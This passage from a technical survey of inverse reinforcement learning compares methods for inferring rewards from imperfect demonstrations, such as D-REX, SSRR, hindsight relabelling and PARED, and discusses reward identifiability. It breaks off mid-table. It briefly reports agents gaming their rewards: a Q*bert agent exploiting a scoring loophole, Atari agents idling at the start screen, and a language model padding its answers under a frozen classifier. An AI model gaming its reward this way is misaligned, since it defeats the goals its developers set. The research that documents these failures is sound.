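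The encoder does roughly what the E-step did for demonstrator types, but in one pass and over a continuous range of tasks. The values of $m$ are as arbitrary as the names A and B were. Without labels, PEMIRL relies on the maximum-entropy demonstrator model to connect behaviour to reward. Schwarzer and colleagues therefore say that such methods make inference fast but do not directly allow inference from suboptimal demonstrations.

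### Combining demonstrations with other feedback

People can also express what they want by comparing, rating or interrupting an agent's behaviour. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, treat all of these as evidence about one reward. A network, the reward encoder, outputs a Gaussian for the reward of each state-action pair, and each kind of feedback has its own likelihood:

- **Demonstrations** follow the Boltzmann formula with Q-values.
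- **Comparisons** between two trajectories follow the Boltzmann formula with returns.
- **Ratings** depend on which of several thresholds the trajectory's return exceeds, after some random noise.
- **Stops**, where a person interrupts the agent, become more likely as its mistakes accumulate. The probability of a stop at step $t$ is $1 - \exp(-\lambda \sum_{i \le t} \rho^{\,t-i} \Delta_i)$, where $\Delta_i$ is how much worse the action at step $i$ was than the best one, $\lambda$ is the person's strictness and $\rho$ discounts older mistakes.

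Suppose a robot starts across the flowerbed while its owner watches. With $\lambda = 1$, a careful owner stops it with probability 0.632. A hurried owner doesn't consider crossing a mistake, so stops it with probability 0. Under this model, a single stop therefore proves that the owner is careful. This is as brittle as assuming an optimal demonstrator, because if a hurried owner presses the button by accident, the robot permanently rules out the correct hypothesis.

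MAVRL adds up the log-likelihoods and fits everything at once, without an explicit weight for comparisons relative to demonstrations, but the noise parameter in each likelihood still affects their relative influence. A higher $\beta$ for comparisons gives them more influence, just as it did for the observed walks. MAVRL also keeps AVRIL's single Q-function, so the doubts about AVRIL's uncertainty estimates probably apply to it too.

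MAVRL's encoder reads states and actions instead of trajectories, so a new person's feedback requires training a new encoder. Despite the "amortised" in its name, MAVRL therefore does not produce a learned posterior in the sense of SRI. Training is still quick on small grids, taking about five seconds compared with roughly 155 for sampling.

Using all four kinds of feedback gave the best or nearly the best policies in four of six simulated environments. In Lunar Lander, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, on a scale where a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. The combinations received more feedback in total than the single types did. When Baur and colleagues held the total constant, combinations still did well in the continuous environments, but in the grid environments a single informative type often beat a mixture.

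They also tested what happens when a likelihood is wrong. On two of the grids, a learner using all four kinds of feedback kept at least 90% of its original performance when the likelihood for comparisons, ratings or stops was corrupted. It kept only 38% and 50% when it underestimated how noisy the demonstrations were, and corrupting all four likelihoods was hardly worse. Extra feedback can therefore compensate for several kinds of error, but apparently not for a wrong model of the demonstrator. All the feedback in these experiments was simulated.

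### When new demonstrators differ from the training examples

The main objection to the supervised position is that it requires new trajectories to come from the same distribution as the training ones. Suppose the network is trained on residents who all know both routes, and is then applied to newcomers, half of whom have never heard of the long one. When a resident takes S, the probability that they are careful is 0.269. For a newcomer who takes S it is 0.423, because many careful newcomers don't know of an alternative. The network still outputs 0.269 for newcomers, and more data from residents will only fix its estimate more firmly at that value.

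A network trained on simulated walkers with $\beta = 1$ can at best reproduce the posterior that Bayes' theorem gives with $\beta = 1$. The network is faster but relies on the same assumption about $\beta$, which is harder to notice because it is in the code that generated the data. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, a planner trained on simulated optimal agents recovered 87.3% of the reward from optimal demonstrators and 8.5% from Boltzmann ones. When trained on simulated Boltzmann agents instead, the same planner recovered 73.9% from optimal demonstrators and 90.7% from Boltzmann ones.

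Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour must be of the same kind in training and in use, and they tested SRI only under that condition. They reply that nobody needs to know or model what kind it is. This is an advantage over the Bayesian position, because recruiting people who resemble the eventual users is easier than writing down how those users make decisions, and researchers can test the network on new people whose tasks they know.

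A network can also adapt to the demonstrators whose rewards it infers. Shah and colleagues' version without labels started from the planner that recovered 8.5% from Boltzmann demonstrators. Adjusting the planner and the rewards together on those demonstrators' behaviour raised this to 91.3%. But this used 8,000 complete policies and worked only because the demonstrators were already fairly close to optimal.

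With simulated data, another remedy is to vary the demonstrators. Suppose half the simulated walkers have $\beta = 0.5$ and half have $\beta = 3$. After seeing L, L, S, a learner that assumes $\beta = 3$ gives "careful" a probability of 0.953. A network trained on the mixture learns that inconsistent walks like this usually come from the noisier walkers, and gives 0.676. But it can only recognise kinds of behaviour that the simulation included. If every simulated walker knows both routes, the network will still treat a newcomer's short walk as a sign of hurry.

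## The self-labelling position: let the learner label trajectories itself

The supervised position needs behaviour with known rewards, which are hard to obtain. Ranking demonstrations from worst to best is easier than giving each one a numerical reward, but *SPLASH!* (2025) notes that even ranking often takes people many hours. In the self-labelling position, the learner produces the labels and then trains on them.

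The information in such labels comes from an assumption that each method's designers supply, for example that a person's walks home are better than random ones. The main argument for self-labelling is that this assumption can be much weaker than a full demonstrator model and still yield thousands of labels without taking up human time. However, the labels all depend on the same assumption, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

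### Ranking trajectories by their noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, introduced Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX). It assumes that the demonstrator does better than chance, and that adding more random actions to the demonstrator's behaviour makes it worse. The method has five steps:

1. Fit a policy to the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
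2. Run this policy at several noise levels. At noise level $\epsilon$, each action is random with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise comes from the cloned policy.
3. Rank each run above the runs with more noise.
4. Train a reward network $r_\theta$ to agree with the rankings.
5. Train a new policy on that reward by reinforcement learning.

Take all $N$ pairs of runs with different noise levels. In each pair, let $\tau_j$ be the less noisy run and $\tau_i$ the noisier one. Step 4 minimises

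$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log\!\Big(1 + e^{\,G_\theta(\tau_i) - G_\theta(\tau_j)}\Big), \qquad G_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} r_\theta(s).$$

Each term in the loss is the negative logarithm of a Boltzmann probability with two options, as if someone had compared the two runs and chosen the less noisy one. T-REX, an earlier method from the same group, used this loss with rankings that people supplied. Training needs no planning because the learner only has to add up predicted rewards along recorded runs.

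Suppose a careful person takes the long route (L) on 73.1% of their walks home and the short route (S) on the rest. The cloned policy does the same, while a random walker takes each route half the time. If we pair each cloned walk with a random one and keep only the pairs in which the routes differ, the cloned walk took L in 73.1% of them. The loss is therefore lowest when L is worth 1 more than S, as in the careful reward. An agent trained on this reward always takes L, so it does better than the demonstrator.

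D-REX inferred this without a value of $\beta$, but the method requires the person to do better than chance. If someone takes the short route every evening because they have never heard of the long one, D-REX will infer that they prefer the short one. The size of the inferred gap between L and S also depends on the noise levels. If the noisy walks are only half random, the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.53, although L still scores higher.

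### When the learner can do better than the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues proved a condition under which a learned reward guarantees improvement on the demonstrator. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, and the learned reward differs from the true one by $e(s)$ in state $s$. The new policy $\hat\pi$ then earns more than the demonstrations $D$ if

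$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) > \Delta_\Phi + \frac{2 \max_s |e(s)|}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $J$ is the expected return under the true reward, and $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. $\Delta_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the discounted feature counts of $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. Reward errors of up to 0.05 make the last term as large as 10, and the guarantee then covers only demonstrators whose expected return is more than 10 below that of $\pi^*$.

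A worse demonstrator makes the condition easier to meet because there is more room for improvement, but in practice it also produces a cloned policy closer to random, which leaves less contrast for the rankings to capture. The condition on $\Delta_\Phi$ is demanding too, because it requires the new policy to behave much like the true optimal one. The theorem does not involve noise, so it does not show that D-REX's rankings lead to an accurate reward.

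For the noise assumption, Brown and colleagues give a separate argument. Suppose the cloned policy takes the best action with probability $c$ in every state, and there are many possible actions. In a run of $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes is then about

$$T\,\big(1 - c\,(1-\epsilon)\big).$$

With $c = 0.8$ and 1,000 steps, this gives 200 mistakes without noise, 600 when half the actions are random, and 1,000 when all of them are. Every mistake counts equally in this argument, although one wrong step at the edge of a cliff does more harm than many in a field. Brown and colleagues therefore also added noise to cloned policies in nine simulated tasks, and performance fell almost steadily as the noise increased.

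Brown and colleagues also argue for rankings because they give more information than a choice of the best option. Someone who always picks the best of three options shows nothing about how the other two compare. If each correct comparison rules out half of the remaining wrong rewards, seven comparisons rule out 99% of them. But this calculation assumes random comparisons under the true reward, which the learner doesn't have, so they offer noise as a practical substitute.

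### How well D-REX worked

The demonstrators were partly trained reinforcement learning agents. D-REX started from one 1,000-step demonstration for each simulated robot task and ten demonstrations for each Atari game. It then produced 100 noisy runs per task and sampled as many as 40,000 ranked pairs of excerpts from them. The last column of the table gives the score of an agent whose only reward was 1 for each step it survived.

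| Task | Best demonstration | Behavioural cloning | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (robot) | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 188 | −116 | 973 | not tested |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
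| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks without any human rankings. The survival reward also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, so much of D-REX's gain in those games may come from staying alive longer. The Q\*bert agent also exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The gains in Enduro and Seaquest are more convincing because an agent can survive indefinitely in those games by doing nothing.

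The labels involved some human input. In early attempts, some Atari agents sat at the start screen and collected small rewards forever. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding, for each game, four runs in which the agent did nothing and ranking them last. They also ran reinforcement learning three times per task and reported the run with the best true score, which a learner without access to the true reward could not have identified.

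### Correcting the noise assumption

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels, and Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, show why this is a problem. Take three runs with increasing noise and returns $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, and hold $r_1$ and $r_3$ fixed. The terms of the loss that involve $r_2$ are

$$-\log \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} - \log \frac{e^{r_2}}{e^{r_2} + e^{r_3}},$$

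and they are lowest at $r_2 = (r_1 + r_3)/2$. The middle run gets a return halfway between the others whether it had 50% noise or 1%. In practice the effect is probably milder, because a run with 1% noise visits nearly the same states as a clean one, and the network has to give the same state the same reward in both.

Chen and colleagues then measured how performance really falls with noise, using trained agents in five Atari games and five robot tasks. It followed an S-shaped curve,

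$$\sigma(\eta) = \frac{c}{1 + \exp(-k(\eta - x_0))} + y_0,$$

where $\eta$ is the noise level and the other four parameters depend on the task. The curve explained 99.6% of the variance on average, against 81.2% for D-REX's implicit assumption.

Their method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), estimates this curve without knowing the true reward. It starts with adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains a policy together with a reward that distinguishes the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. SSRR runs this policy with different amounts of noise, scores the runs with the AIRL reward and fits the curve to the scores. It then trains a new reward so that each run's total reward matches the curve at that run's noise level. Chen and colleagues also introduced Noisy-AIRL, which adds noise during AIRL training so that the AIRL reward is more reliable in the bad states that noisy runs reach.

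The table shows how closely the learned rewards correlated with the true ones. "Cloned" runs come from behavioural cloning, as in the original D-REX.

| Robot | D-REX, cloned runs | SSRR, cloned runs | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL runs | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | −0.050 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

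On cloned runs, fitting the curve made hardly any difference. Most of the improvement on Hopper came from better runs, while the improvement on Ant required both changes. Policies trained on SSRR's rewards scored 76% to 110% higher than those trained on D-REX's. For each method, however, Chen and colleagues trained policies on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward.

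They also taught a real robot arm to hit topspin shots in table tennis from five mediocre demonstrations. Its successful returns were 32% faster than the demonstrations, and it succeeded on 75% of attempts, compared with 20% for AIRL alone. SSRR still depends on the outside assumptions that the curve is S-shaped and that the AIRL reward is accurate enough to locate it.

Even correct rankings can lead to the wrong reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give an example with three actions, where only the first has any value. One demonstrator always takes the first action. Two others take it rarely, say 1% of the time, and otherwise take the second action. A fourth always takes the third. The learner receives three rankings, which correctly place each of the other demonstrators above the fourth. If the rewards must be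 non-negative and add up to 1, the ranking loss is lowest when the second action gets all the reward, because two of the three higher-ranked demonstrators nearly always took it. An agent trained on this reward learns to take the second action, which has no value.

Kim and colleagues also apply this result to D-REX, but the result depends on some comparisons being missing. If the learner is also told that the first demonstrator is better than the two who usually take the second action, the same loss gives all the reward to the first action. D-REX compares trajectories across its whole range of noise levels, so it is less prone to this failure than a learner with a few scattered rankings.

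*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains, and that D-REX assumes demonstrations of similar quality. Long tasks are also difficult. T-REX learned poor rewards for the game Montezuma's Revenge, and *SPLASH!* suggests that this is partly because different stages of a long game are hard to compare.

Newer methods still use the noise assumption, sometimes more cautiously. *PROF* (2025) has a language model write several candidate reward functions as code. It then keeps the one that most consistently scores the expert's trajectories above noisy copies and other recorded behaviour. It adds no noise to the last step of a trajectory, because a random final action can turn a failure into a success.

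### Assigning trajectories to tasks in hindsight

Hindsight relabelling labels a trajectory with a task it performs well, rather than with its quality as D-REX does. For example, if a robot was supposed to put a cup on a shelf but left it on the table, its trajectory is still a good example of putting a cup on a table. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* derives the best way to choose such labels. The outside information is a set of tasks with known reward functions and the probability $p(\psi)$ of each task $\psi$.

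Let $G_\psi(\tau)$ be the total reward of trajectory $\tau$ on task $\psi$, and let $p_0(\tau)$ be the part of its probability that comes from the starting state and the transitions. Ideally, the training data would have the distribution

$$p(\tau, \psi) = p(\psi)\, \frac{p_0(\tau)\, e^{G_\psi(\tau)}}{Z(\psi)},$$

in which each task comes with mostly high-reward trajectories and $Z(\psi)$ makes the probabilities for that task add up to 1. The learner has already recorded its trajectories, so it can choose only the label distribution $q(\psi \mid \tau)$. Minimising the KL divergence from the ideal distribution means maximising, for each trajectory,

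$$\sum_\psi q(\psi \mid \tau) \big[ \log p(\psi) + G_\psi(\tau) - \log Z(\psi) - \log q(\psi \mid \tau) \big].$$

The term $p_0(\tau)$ drops out because it is the same for every task. The maximum is at

$$q(\psi \mid \tau) \propto p(\psi)\, \exp\big(G_\psi(\tau) - \log Z(\psi)\big),$$

which is exactly the posterior from maximum-entropy IRL when the candidate rewards are the known tasks.

The term $\log Z(\psi)$ is large for tasks on which high returns are easy to get. Subtracting it prevents the easiest task from claiming every trajectory. Computing it exactly would require a sum over all possible trajectories, so the method estimates it from a batch of $B$ recorded ones, as the logarithm of their average exponentiated return:

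$$\log Z(\psi) \approx \log \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} e^{G_\psi(\tau_i)}.$$

Suppose the batch contains two trajectories and the two tasks are equally likely beforehand. Trajectory A earns 10 on task 1 and 1 on task 2, and trajectory B earns 9 and 3. Both earn more on task 1, so choosing the task with the highest raw reward would assign both to it. The estimates of $\log Z$ are 9.62 for task 1 and 2.43 for task 2, and subtracting them gives different labels:

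| Trajectory | Task 1 return minus log Z | Task 2 return minus log Z | Probability of task 1 | Probability of task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | −1.43 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| B | −0.62 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

These labels are relative to the batch. If both trajectories had earned 50 less on task 2, the probabilities would be the same, and B would still get the label "task 2" after doing very badly at it. The label means that B is the better of the two examples, but B may not be good enough to learn from.

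An older technique, hindsight experience replay (HER), is a special case. HER relabels a failed attempt to reach one place as a successful attempt to reach the place where it ended. The formula gives the same label if the reward is minus infinity for ending anywhere but the goal.

### What the improvement lemma guarantees

*Rewriting History with Inverse RL* proves that relabelling never increases the KL divergence between the data and the ideal distribution. This follows because the formula gives the best available option, and keeping the original labels is one of the options. A second lemma shows that the improvement is at least the average KL divergence between the original labels and the new ones.

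Both lemmas assume known reward functions and task probabilities, and use the exact $Z$. They therefore guarantee that the labels fit the rewards the learner was given, which may not include the demonstrator's own. Suppose someone takes the long route home to post a letter, finds that the postbox has gone, and walks on. If the known tasks are "save time" and "spare the flowers", relabelling will label the walk "spare the flowers". This label is useful for training an agent to spare flowers, even though it is wrong about why the person took that route.

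In the experiments, relabelling with inverse RL learned at least as fast as the alternatives on six goal-reaching tasks. When the rewards were made extremely rare on two of them, it was the only method that learned anything. HER did worse than random relabelling on some tasks. Inverse RL relabelling also worked for tasks that HER can't handle, such as making a simulated walker trade off speed, height and effort.

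A further test used 900 demonstrations of nine manipulation tasks, with the task labels removed. A single policy cloned from all the demonstrations did no better than random. Inferring the tasks first and then cloning the behaviour for each task worked much better, although the learner still needed the nine reward functions.

### Comparing a trajectory with earlier attempts

Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020), in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, solve the same problem without estimating $Z$. Their method, approximate IRL relabelling (AIR), draws $K$ random candidate tasks and asks on which of them a trajectory did best relative to the $N$ most recent ones:

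$$\psi' = \arg\max_{\psi} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{G_\psi(\tau) \ge G_\psi(\tau_j)\}.$$

In the example above, A ranks above B on task 1 and B ranks above A on task 2, so AIR also assigns each trajectory to the task it suits. Since only the order matters, no task is assigned more trajectories just because its rewards are larger. A version that takes less compute subtracts the current policy's expected return on each task, which plays a similar role to $\log Z$ but requires an accurate value estimate.

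Li and colleagues tested the two versions on five simulated tasks. Both versions beat random relabelling, no relabelling and, where it applied, HER. AIR sometimes needed only 20% as many interactions with the environment as the baselines.

They also checked whether the labels were correct by training a policy to reach goals while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its energy use, running it on 1,000 tasks, and comparing each true task with the inferred one. AIR recovered the weight on energy fairly well, with some noise. The version that needs less computation was slightly more precise except when that weight was large, and choosing the task with the highest raw reward did poorly. This test used a fully trained policy, whose trajectories were close to optimal for some task.

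The same assumption appears in one of their examples, where the agent follows a curved path to its goal. AIR infers a task with an obstacle inside the curve, because only an obstacle would make the detour worthwhile. Li and colleagues present this as a strength, and it is one for training, since the path is a good example of avoiding such an obstacle. But if the agent had just steered badly, the inference about what it was trying to do would be wrong.

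Recent work applies hindsight relabelling to instructions in ordinary language, which have no written reward function. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relabels a robot's failed attempts with instructions describing what the robot did accomplish, and trains the robot on these while it is still learning the original task. *AgentHER* (2026) does this for language-model agents. One model writes a new request that the failed trajectory would satisfy, and a model from a different family must confirm every claim in it. Without known reward functions, the labels are only as reliable as the models' judgement of what happened.

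### Treating the demonstrator's answers as good and the learner's as worse

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, use an even simpler source of labels. They assume that a demonstrator's answers to a set of prompts are better than those of the language model they want to improve, so they label every demonstration "good" and every answer from the model "worse". Their method, Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations (PARED), trains a classifier to tell the two apart and uses the classifier's score as the reward.

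The classifier sees only eight features of an answer, $\phi(\tau)$: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the shares of five topics, and the length. It estimates the probability that the answer is a demonstration as

$$D(\tau) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-(w \cdot P_2(\phi(\tau)) + b)\big)}, \qquad r(\tau) = \log D(\tau),$$

where $P_2$ lists the features, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward therefore has only 44 weights and a constant, and a person can read them. But it can't capture anything about the demonstrations that the eight features leave out.

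Each audience, adults and children, had its own classifier. The classifier for adults scored a random demonstration higher than a random answer from one language model 83.3% of the time, and the classifier for children did so 91.0% of the time. Chance would be 50%.

Wiliński and colleagues then used the reward to pick the best of 16 answers by the same model. Excluding ties, a judge preferred the chosen answer to a random one in 58.2% of cases. They suggest the gain was modest because the 16 answers were too similar. Another possible reason is that telling two authors apart is a different problem from telling good answers from bad ones. If the careful person always carries an umbrella and the robot never does, a classifier will separate their walks perfectly by the umbrella, but that won't help it choose between two of the robot's routes.

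The reward was more useful for training. The next table shows how often the judge preferred a 3-billion-parameter model after training to the same model before training. Fine-tuning here means training the model to reproduce 4,000 demonstrations, which is behavioural cloning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a standard method that trains on pairs of answers, here a demonstration and one of the model's own answers.

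| Further training | From the original model | From the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.0% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as reward | 72.4% | 73.8% |

PARED improved the fine-tuned model from 79.0% to 85.8% without training on any new demonstrations. In the last row, maximising the average score made the fine-tuned model worse, which suggests that the demonstrations add something to the raw scores. For a second model, from the Gemma family, maximising the average score worked better than PARED. It raised the fine-tuned model from 50.1% to 75.9%, while PARED raised it to 61.8%.

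### Length exploitation

PARED refits its classifier during training, using the model's latest answers. To test training without this step, Wiliński and colleagues froze the first classifier, which gave longer answers higher scores, and trained the fine-tuned model on it. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The classification score fell to 0.076, which means about 92% of the time the model's answers looked more like demonstrations than the demonstrations themselves did. With refitting, answers stayed near 648 tokens and the classification score near 0.54.

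| Start and features | Frozen classifier | Refitted classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, with length | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuned model, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Original model, with length | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Original model, without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Removing length from the features prevented most of the damage, even with a frozen classifier. Starting from the original model, removing length helped far more than refitting did. This kind of repair is possible because anyone who inspects the weights can see the large positive weight on length. If the feature were harder to interpret, the problem might go unnoticed.

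In the walk-home example, refitting the classifier changes what the agent learns. Suppose the careful person takes L 73.1% of the time and the agent starts by choosing at random. An ideal classifier gives L a probability of $0.731/(0.731 + 0.5) = 0.594$ of being the person's walk, and S a probability of 0.350. If the agent trains on this frozen reward, it learns to always take L and does better than the person. If the classifier is then refitted, the probability for L falls to 0.422 and the probability for S rises to 1, because only the person now takes S. The reward then pushes the agent back towards S until it takes L 73.1% of the time.

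With a frozen classifier, the agent can therefore go further than the demonstrator, which helped in the flowers case and hurt in the length case. Refitting the classifier pulls the agent back towards imitating the demonstrator, including the demonstrator's mistakes. Wiliński and colleagues describe PARED as classical adversarial imitation learning applied to language models.

But imitation does not fully explain the 85.8%. When PARED started from the fine-tuned model, the model's features moved further from those of the demonstrations overall, even though its win rate rose. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may reflect the judge's preference for a certain style or length.

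Despite the paper's title, no human wrote or judged any of these answers. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations for the main experiments, a Gemma model scored helpfulness and harmlessness, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decided which answers were better. Using three model families makes it less likely that a model is favouring its own style, and the fixed demonstrations tie the labels to something the learner didn't produce. The results are good evidence that a small reward can carry information from one model's answers to another model, but they tell us little about whether it would recover what a human demonstrator wanted.

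## The sceptical position: behaviour alone does not determine preferences

Every method so far adds assumptions or labelled examples to the trajectories. Sceptics argue that this is unavoidable, because many rewards fit the same behaviour equally well.

Sceptics raise two different problems. The first is that several rewards may fit the same trajectories, even when it is known exactly how the demonstrator turns rewards into behaviour. More varied observations can largely solve this. The second is that if it is not known how the demonstrator makes decisions, any reward can fit the behaviour, and no amount of observation is enough to identify the right one.

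### Rewards that predict the same behaviour

Suppose the long route home (L) ends at the person's front gate and the short route (S) ends at the back door. Someone who takes the long route may want to spare the flowers on the short one, or may like coming in by the front gate. Both rewards make L worth 1 more than S. The two preferences would lead to different choices only if the routes swapped endpoints.

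| Reward | Probability of L today | Probability of L after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for taking the long route | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1 for coming in by the front gate | 0.731 | 0.269 |

Once the paths changed, an agent trained on the second reward would cross the flowerbed every evening, even if the person had always wanted to spare the flowers.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the general pattern in 1999 and called it potential-based shaping. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and define a new reward

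$$\tilde R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Phi(s')].$$

With no discounting and a potential of 1 at the front gate and 0 elsewhere, this formula turns the first reward in the table into the second.

To see why behaviour stays the same, guess that the new Q-function is $\tilde Q(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) + \Phi(s)$ and put it into the Bellman equation:

$$\tilde R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') + \Phi(s')\Big] = Q^*(s,a) + \Phi(s).$$

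The two terms in $\Phi(s')$ cancel, so the guess is right. Every action in a state gains the same amount $\Phi(s)$, so the Boltzmann formula has a factor $e^{\beta \Phi(s)}$ in both numerator and denominator, which cancels. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the same derivation for the maximum-entropy model, in which a smooth function replaces the maximum.

The converse also holds. If two rewards give the same choice probabilities at the same $\beta$, they must also give the same gaps between Q-values within each state. Their Q-functions can then differ only by some $\Phi(s)$, and the Bellman equation gives the formula above. Magnac and Thesmar proved a result of this kind in 2002, and *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved it for maximum-entropy demonstrators. For the park with 1,000 squares and 4,000 unknown rewards,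 the potentials leave 1,000 degrees of freedom that no amount of data can remove. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the rewards of state-action pairs the demonstrator never reaches are also undetermined.

Noisy demonstrators are the favourable case, because their choice probabilities show how much better one action is than another. The demonstrators in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* were exactly optimal, so even more rewards could explain their behaviour. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

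Shaping is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. The potentials cancel along a trajectory, so every trajectory from a given start gains the same amount. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that the difference in value between any two policies is therefore the same under every reward that fits. The logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities is one of these rewards. For the careful person at $\beta = 1$, this reward is −0.313 for L and −1.313 for S, a gap of exactly 1, so an agent that maximises it always takes L.

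Doing better than the demonstrator is therefore the only one of the three reasons for inferring a reward that still holds. A reward with the wrong potentials may fail under new transitions or a new discount factor, and a person who inspects it may read a liking for the front gate as a liking for flowers.

### Fixing the reward by convention

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by declaring the reward of one action in every state. In John Rust's model of when a bus company replaces its engines, this anchor action is replacing the engine, whose cost is known. If the anchor action $a_s$ has reward 0, Kang shows that the value $V(s)$ of each state in the maximum-entropy model is the only solution of

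$$V(s) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \mid s, a_s}[V(s')] - \log \pi(a_s \mid s).$$

Everything on the right-hand side except $V$ comes from the observed policy and the transitions. Once $V$ is known, the action probabilities give $Q$, and the Bellman equation gives the reward of every action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises this to the case where a weighted average of the rewards in each state is fixed.

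Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", since it rules out no behaviour. But the anchor has to be true if it is used to make predictions about a new environment. Suppose the only available action at the front gate is to go in. If the analyst sets the value of this action to 0, the learner infers that the person likes the long route, and if the analyst sets it to 1, the learner infers that the person likes the gate. The trajectories are the same in both cases, so the analyst's choice determines the prediction of what the person will do after the paths change. An anchor is much safer when it comes from separate data, such as medical records that include patients' outcomes.

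Machine-learning researchers have tried instead to learn which part of the reward is potential. Adversarial IRL, the method behind the crawling "ant", uses separate networks for the reward and the potential. Kang shows that even when training succeeds perfectly, the method identifies only the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. Separating the reward from the potential requires the restrictions on transitions and rewards mentioned earlier and a sufficiently connected environment.

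### Watching the demonstrator in several environments

One evening's behaviour after the paths change would be evidence about which reward the person has. Cao and colleagues proved that observing behaviour under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the environments are too similar, and the reward remains ambiguous, if one potential in the first and another in the second produce the same shaped reward. Repaving both routes would not help, because they would still end in the same places.

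Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the observations can come from one person whose environment changes over time. They also prove that some rewards still cannot be identified when part of the state is beyond the demonstrator's control. For instance, a person's enjoyment of sunshine will never show in their choice between two routes, because neither route changes the weather.

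*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that a reward must be identified up to a constant to transfer generally to new transitions. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) set the more practical goal of finding a reward that can be optimised in each of a chosen set of environments with a loss of at most $\varepsilon$.

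In November 2026, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gave the first such guarantee for a learner that chooses the environments itself. The learner first cycles through the available environments until its estimate is reliable. After that, it always picks the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward it knows least about. The guarantee assumes that:

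- the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model exactly, with known randomness, and adapts fully to every environment;
- the reward is a weighted sum of known features;
- the states, actions and available environments are finite in number.

With $n$ rounds of $m$ trajectories each, the regret in an environment $P$ is then, up to constants and logarithms, at most

$$\frac{d_*\, d_U}{n\,m} + g_\perp(P)\, B^2.$$

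Here $d_U$ is the number of independent directions of the reward that the available environments can reveal, $d_*$ also accounts for how noisy the demonstrations are, and $B$ limits the size of the weights. The first term halves when the number of trajectories doubles, and does not grow with the number of environments. This requires the initial cycling to take up at most half of the rounds, which limits how many trajectories per round are useful. The factor $g_\perp(P)$ measures how much the best behaviour in $P$ depends on directions that none of the available environments reveals. It is zero for environments in the set but may be nonzero for others, in which case more demonstrations cannot reduce it.

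The researchers tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. Rewards transferred poorly between all pairs of training environments in the "evenly diverse" sets, while some pairs in the "unevenly diverse" sets were much more alike than others.

| Method | Evenly diverse training set | Unevenly diverse training set |
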